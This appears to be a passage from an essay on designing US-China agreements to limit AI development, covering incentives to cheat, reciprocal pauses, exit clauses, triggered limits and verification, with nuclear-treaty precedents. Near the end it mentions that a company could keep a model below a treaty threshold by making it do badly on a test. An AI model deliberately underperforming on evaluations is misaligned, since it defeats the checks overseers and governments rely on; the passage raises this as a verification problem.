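Small steps make cheating less rewarding as well as less harmful. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state scored 8 if it raced while its rival held back, 6 if both held back and 3 if both raced. If these are scores for a whole year and the two states renew their agreement every month, cheating for one month gains a state only a twelfth of the 2-point difference between 8 and 6, or 0.17 points. A state that cheats in the first month loses 2.75 points if its rival notices and both race for the remaining 11 months. Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival notices would therefore deter cheating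 in each of the first five months.

An agreement with an announced end is weakest in its last month. A state that cheats then has no future cooperation to lose, so each side expects the other to cheat. That gives both a reason to cheat in the month before, and so on back to the start. An agreement that the two sides keep renewing, with no announced end, avoids this problem. Asia Society expects something similar from the official talks, with at least one or two years of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, first addressing cyber attacks and biological misuse.

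None of this would reassure a government that expects AI to improve itself from roughly human level to superintelligence within weeks, because even a small step would be too risky if a month of cheating could decide the contest.

In a reciprocal pause, one state stops first for a fixed time and extends the pause only if the other joins. A three-month American pause would shorten the American lead by at most three months if China advanced at the pace the United States had kept before the pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried a reciprocal pause in nuclear testing from November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series that it had clearly prepared in advance. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

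Foreign instruments detected the Soviet explosions quickly, so the United States lost little time. A state that secretly resumed training an AI model might give no comparable sign. A reciprocal AI pause would be safer if it first covered something visible, such as the construction of very large data centres. China might still refuse, since a joint pause would keep it behind the United States.

An exit clause can persuade a cautious government to sign, because the government then doesn't have to predict how AI will develop over the next ten years. The INF Treaty let a party leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Notice gives the other side time to prepare. The government in the earlier example needed three months to restart its AI programme, so a shorter period would favour whichever state had secretly prepared to leave. Even a long notice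 period helps little if a state trains models in secret before announcing its departure. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after years of suspected violations, and tested a bomb in 2006.

States can make it harder to abandon an agreement suddenly by changing the equipment as well as the rules. If inspectors removed the fast connections between a data centre's chips and stored them elsewhere, its owner would need longer to switch to training, and the other side could see the work begin.

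Limits triggered by events let governments sign while they still disagree about the danger. An official who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will soon do most AI research could accept a limit that applies only if it does, since he doesn't expect it to take effect, while one who thinks the chance is 80 per cent would see the same agreement as valuable protection. The London naval treaty of 1936 had a related provision, which limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches but raised the limit to 16 if Japan stayed out. Japan stayed out, and the higher limit took effect in 1937.

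Everyone could see whether Japan had signed, but a trigger based on AI research or test results would be harder to verify. A company might not tell its own government how much research its models are doing, let alone a foreign one, and it could keep a model below a threshold by making it do badly on a test. The secret American cyber test couldn't serve as a common trigger either, because China would have to take Washington's word for the result. A public event, such as an AI attack that closes hospitals, would work better, but the limit would take effect only after people had been harmed.

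MIRI's treaty would also need an agreed event to end the halt. Its limits would apply until developers can build superintelligence safely, but nobody has a test for that. If American researchers announced a solution first, Beijing might suspect that Washington wanted to start racing again.
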